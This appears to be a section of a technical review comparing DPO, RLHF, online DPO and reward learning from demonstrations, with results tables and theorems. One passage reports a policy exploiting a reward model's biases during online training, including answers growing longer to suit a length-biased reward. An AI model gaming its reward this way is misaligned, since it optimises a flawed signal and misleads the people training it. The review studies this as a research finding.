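*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that can't write good answers can still judge them well. This is evidence against one part of the generation–verification account, that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because the model must learn to write good answers as well as judge them.

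The implicit reward depends on how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference model. A correct answer can therefore have a high reward while remaining extremely unlikely. To score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one, the policy's total probability of being correct need be no more than

$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

times the reference model's (Theorem 1). With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model is right once in a billion attempts, a policy that is right once in 45,000 attempts can already be a perfect judge.

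The researchers confirmed this with a puzzle that requires finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is simple, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. A model with a billion parameters never wrote a valid route, although it learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy using its implicit reward. A separate reward model reached 98.0%.

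Razin and colleagues trace the usual difference in accuracy to the wording of answers. If the hidden states stay fixed, a training step changes a separate reward model's score for some other answer $y'$ by an amount proportional to

$$h(x',y')\cdot\big[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big],$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of an answer. A paraphrase of the preferred answer usually has a similar hidden state, so its score also rises. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making "yes" more likely as the first word can make "certainly" less likely, even though the two mean the same.

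In a controlled test, models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. The separate reward model and the implicit reward of the directly trained policy both ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the reward model still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit reward ranked only about 2% of them correctly.

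The difference was smaller but still clear with ordinary data. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested how often each kind of reward ranked pairs correctly.

| Test answers | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

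In the last row, the implicit reward did better, so a separate reward model isn't always better. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

These findings are evidence against the generation–verification gap as the reason separate reward models are more accurate. As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, the gap could still explain why the final policies are better. The puzzle experiment shows that a model can learn to compare answers without learning to write them, since it fit the comparisons almost perfectly but still couldn't produce a valid answer. Reinforcement learning would have struggled there too, because the policy produced no valid answers to reward.

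### When the policy or the reward model is too weak

The summary experiments keep the reward model and policy as alike as possible, but developers often use networks of different sizes, and limited training can leave either one short of what the task requires. Shi and colleagues compare methods in such cases, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. Their comparison includes a version of online DPO that collects new labels reflecting people's true preferences, so it gains new information, unlike the version in the summary experiments.

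| What is too limited | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither model | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Only the policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO and online DPO |
| Only the reward model | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Both, but they can express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both |
| Both, and one can express more than the other | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

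Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model, because the policy has to learn how promising each unfinished answer is.

This also affects how much data each model needs. In the paper's example, an answer has two tokens, each with $d$ features. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its features, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. A reward model that exploits this only has to find those features and their weights. A policy also has to account for how good the second token is likely to be, which can depend on all $d$ features of the first.

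With $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the learned reward differences is then roughly

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{for the reward model}, \qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{for DPO}.$$

If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the first error is about a fourteenth of the second, ignoring constants. Real preferences may depend on a larger share of the features. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Yao and others in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the first error is about a third of the second.

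The theorem also has a practical gap, because getting the smaller error requires searching for the best set of $k$ features, which quickly becomes infeasible. A faster method has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. But the result that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ holds only with at least about $d^2$ comparisons, and with that much data the faster method's guarantee is weaker than $d/n$. So the theorem proves that a simple reward can be learned from less data than the corresponding policy, but not that ordinary reward model training does so.

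Their experiments support the general pattern. The researchers used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was weakened and RLHF had the true reward. Online DPO won when only the reward model was weak. It also won when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

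In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce. Shi and colleagues also suggest that PPO may have lost to DPO in one early experiment because its reward was poor. The reward model started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs.

### Fresh answers during training

A reward model can also keep scoring new answers as the policy changes, and several studies suggest this matters. Zeng and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with ties in the rest. They attribute the difference to PPO's use of fresh answers, scored by a reward model that can generalise to them. The comparison also changes the optimiser, so it can't separate the effect of the optimiser from the effect of scoring fresh answers.

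In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on answers written by a copy of the policy, and varied only how often they updated the copy. They never updated it in the offline version, updated it every few steps in the semi-online versions, and updated it after every step in the online version. An existing reward model ranked the answers to general instructions, and a program checked the answers to mathematics problems. They also tested GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

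| Training | Math500 accuracy | Arena-Hard score (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | not tested |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 5 steps | not tested | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. For general instructions, the copy needed more frequent updates because training became unstable when they were 100 steps apart.

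Every DPO row in the table, including the offline one, had the same source of rewards, so the table shows the value of fresh answers, not of learning a reward first. This study's "offline DPO" is close to what Swamy and colleagues call "online DPO", because in both the starting model writes all the answers in advance and something other than a person labels them.

The improvement is consistent with the argument that sampling can't create new information. The reward model had learned from comparisons outside the experiment, and the mathematics checker had the correct answers, so each newly scored answer could give the policy information that its earlier training data lacked. When the reward model and the policy learn from the same comparisons, fresh answers can only help the policy make better use of the information already in those comparisons.

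Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gives more credit to the reward step. Using controlled experiments, Zhang identifies the separate preference model as a key reason why repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline one. Zhang then proposes an offline method that first learns such a model and distils its judgements into the policy. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and took 42% less training time. Because the method is offline, this result suggests that most of the benefit does not require fresh answers.

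Training on fresh answers can also make things worse. In a multilingual experiment in *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above its baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while online DPO, using the same reward model, stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to online training letting the policy find and exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed set of answers. Lanchantin's experiment also used an outside reward model and avoided this failure, but it showed milder signs of the same problem. Its reward model was biased towards long answers, and the policy's answers to general instructions grew longer during training. The researchers corrected for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

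Another reason to stay offline is that generating new attempts throughout training takes a lot of resources, since a research agent may need many searches and page visits to produce one answer. *OffSeeker* (2026) avoids this by collecting several attempts at each task in advance and having a language model score them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives four comparisons per task, or about 21,000 in all, for ordinary DPO. This still uses a separate judge, but only before training starts.

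### Rewards learned from demonstrations

If learning a reward helps in its own right, it should also help when the only human data are demonstrations. SFT and inverse reinforcement learning can train on the same human answers, so testing one against the other keeps the type of data fixed. Swamy and colleagues say that their argument also applies to this case. As evidence, they cite Sun and van der Schaar and Wulfmeier and colleagues, who found that methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did better than SFT.

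Li and colleagues' *Beyond Imitation* experiment is a particularly clean example because the reward and the prompts both came from the SFT data. But the gain is hard to attribute to the reward being simple, because the reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of the finished and halfway SFT models, which is about as complicated as a policy.

The formula for the best policy suggests another explanation. If reinforcement learning uses this reward with a KL penalty towards the finished SFT model, the best policy is

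$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{final}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{halfway}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training would then continue in the direction SFT was already moving. Suppose an answer's probability rose from 8% to 10% in the second half of SFT. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula multiplies its probability by another 1.56 before rescaling. This helps if the later part of SFT was still teaching the model something useful, and hurts if the model had started to overfit.

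SPIN is another reason for caution, because it also beat SFT on the same demonstrations but has no separate reward model. Like many IRL methods, it trains on the model's own answers as well as the human ones. When a method that learns a reward from demonstrations beats SFT, some of the improvement may come from training on the model's own answers. Comparing the method with SPIN on the same demonstrations is therefore a better test of the reward step than comparing it with SFT.
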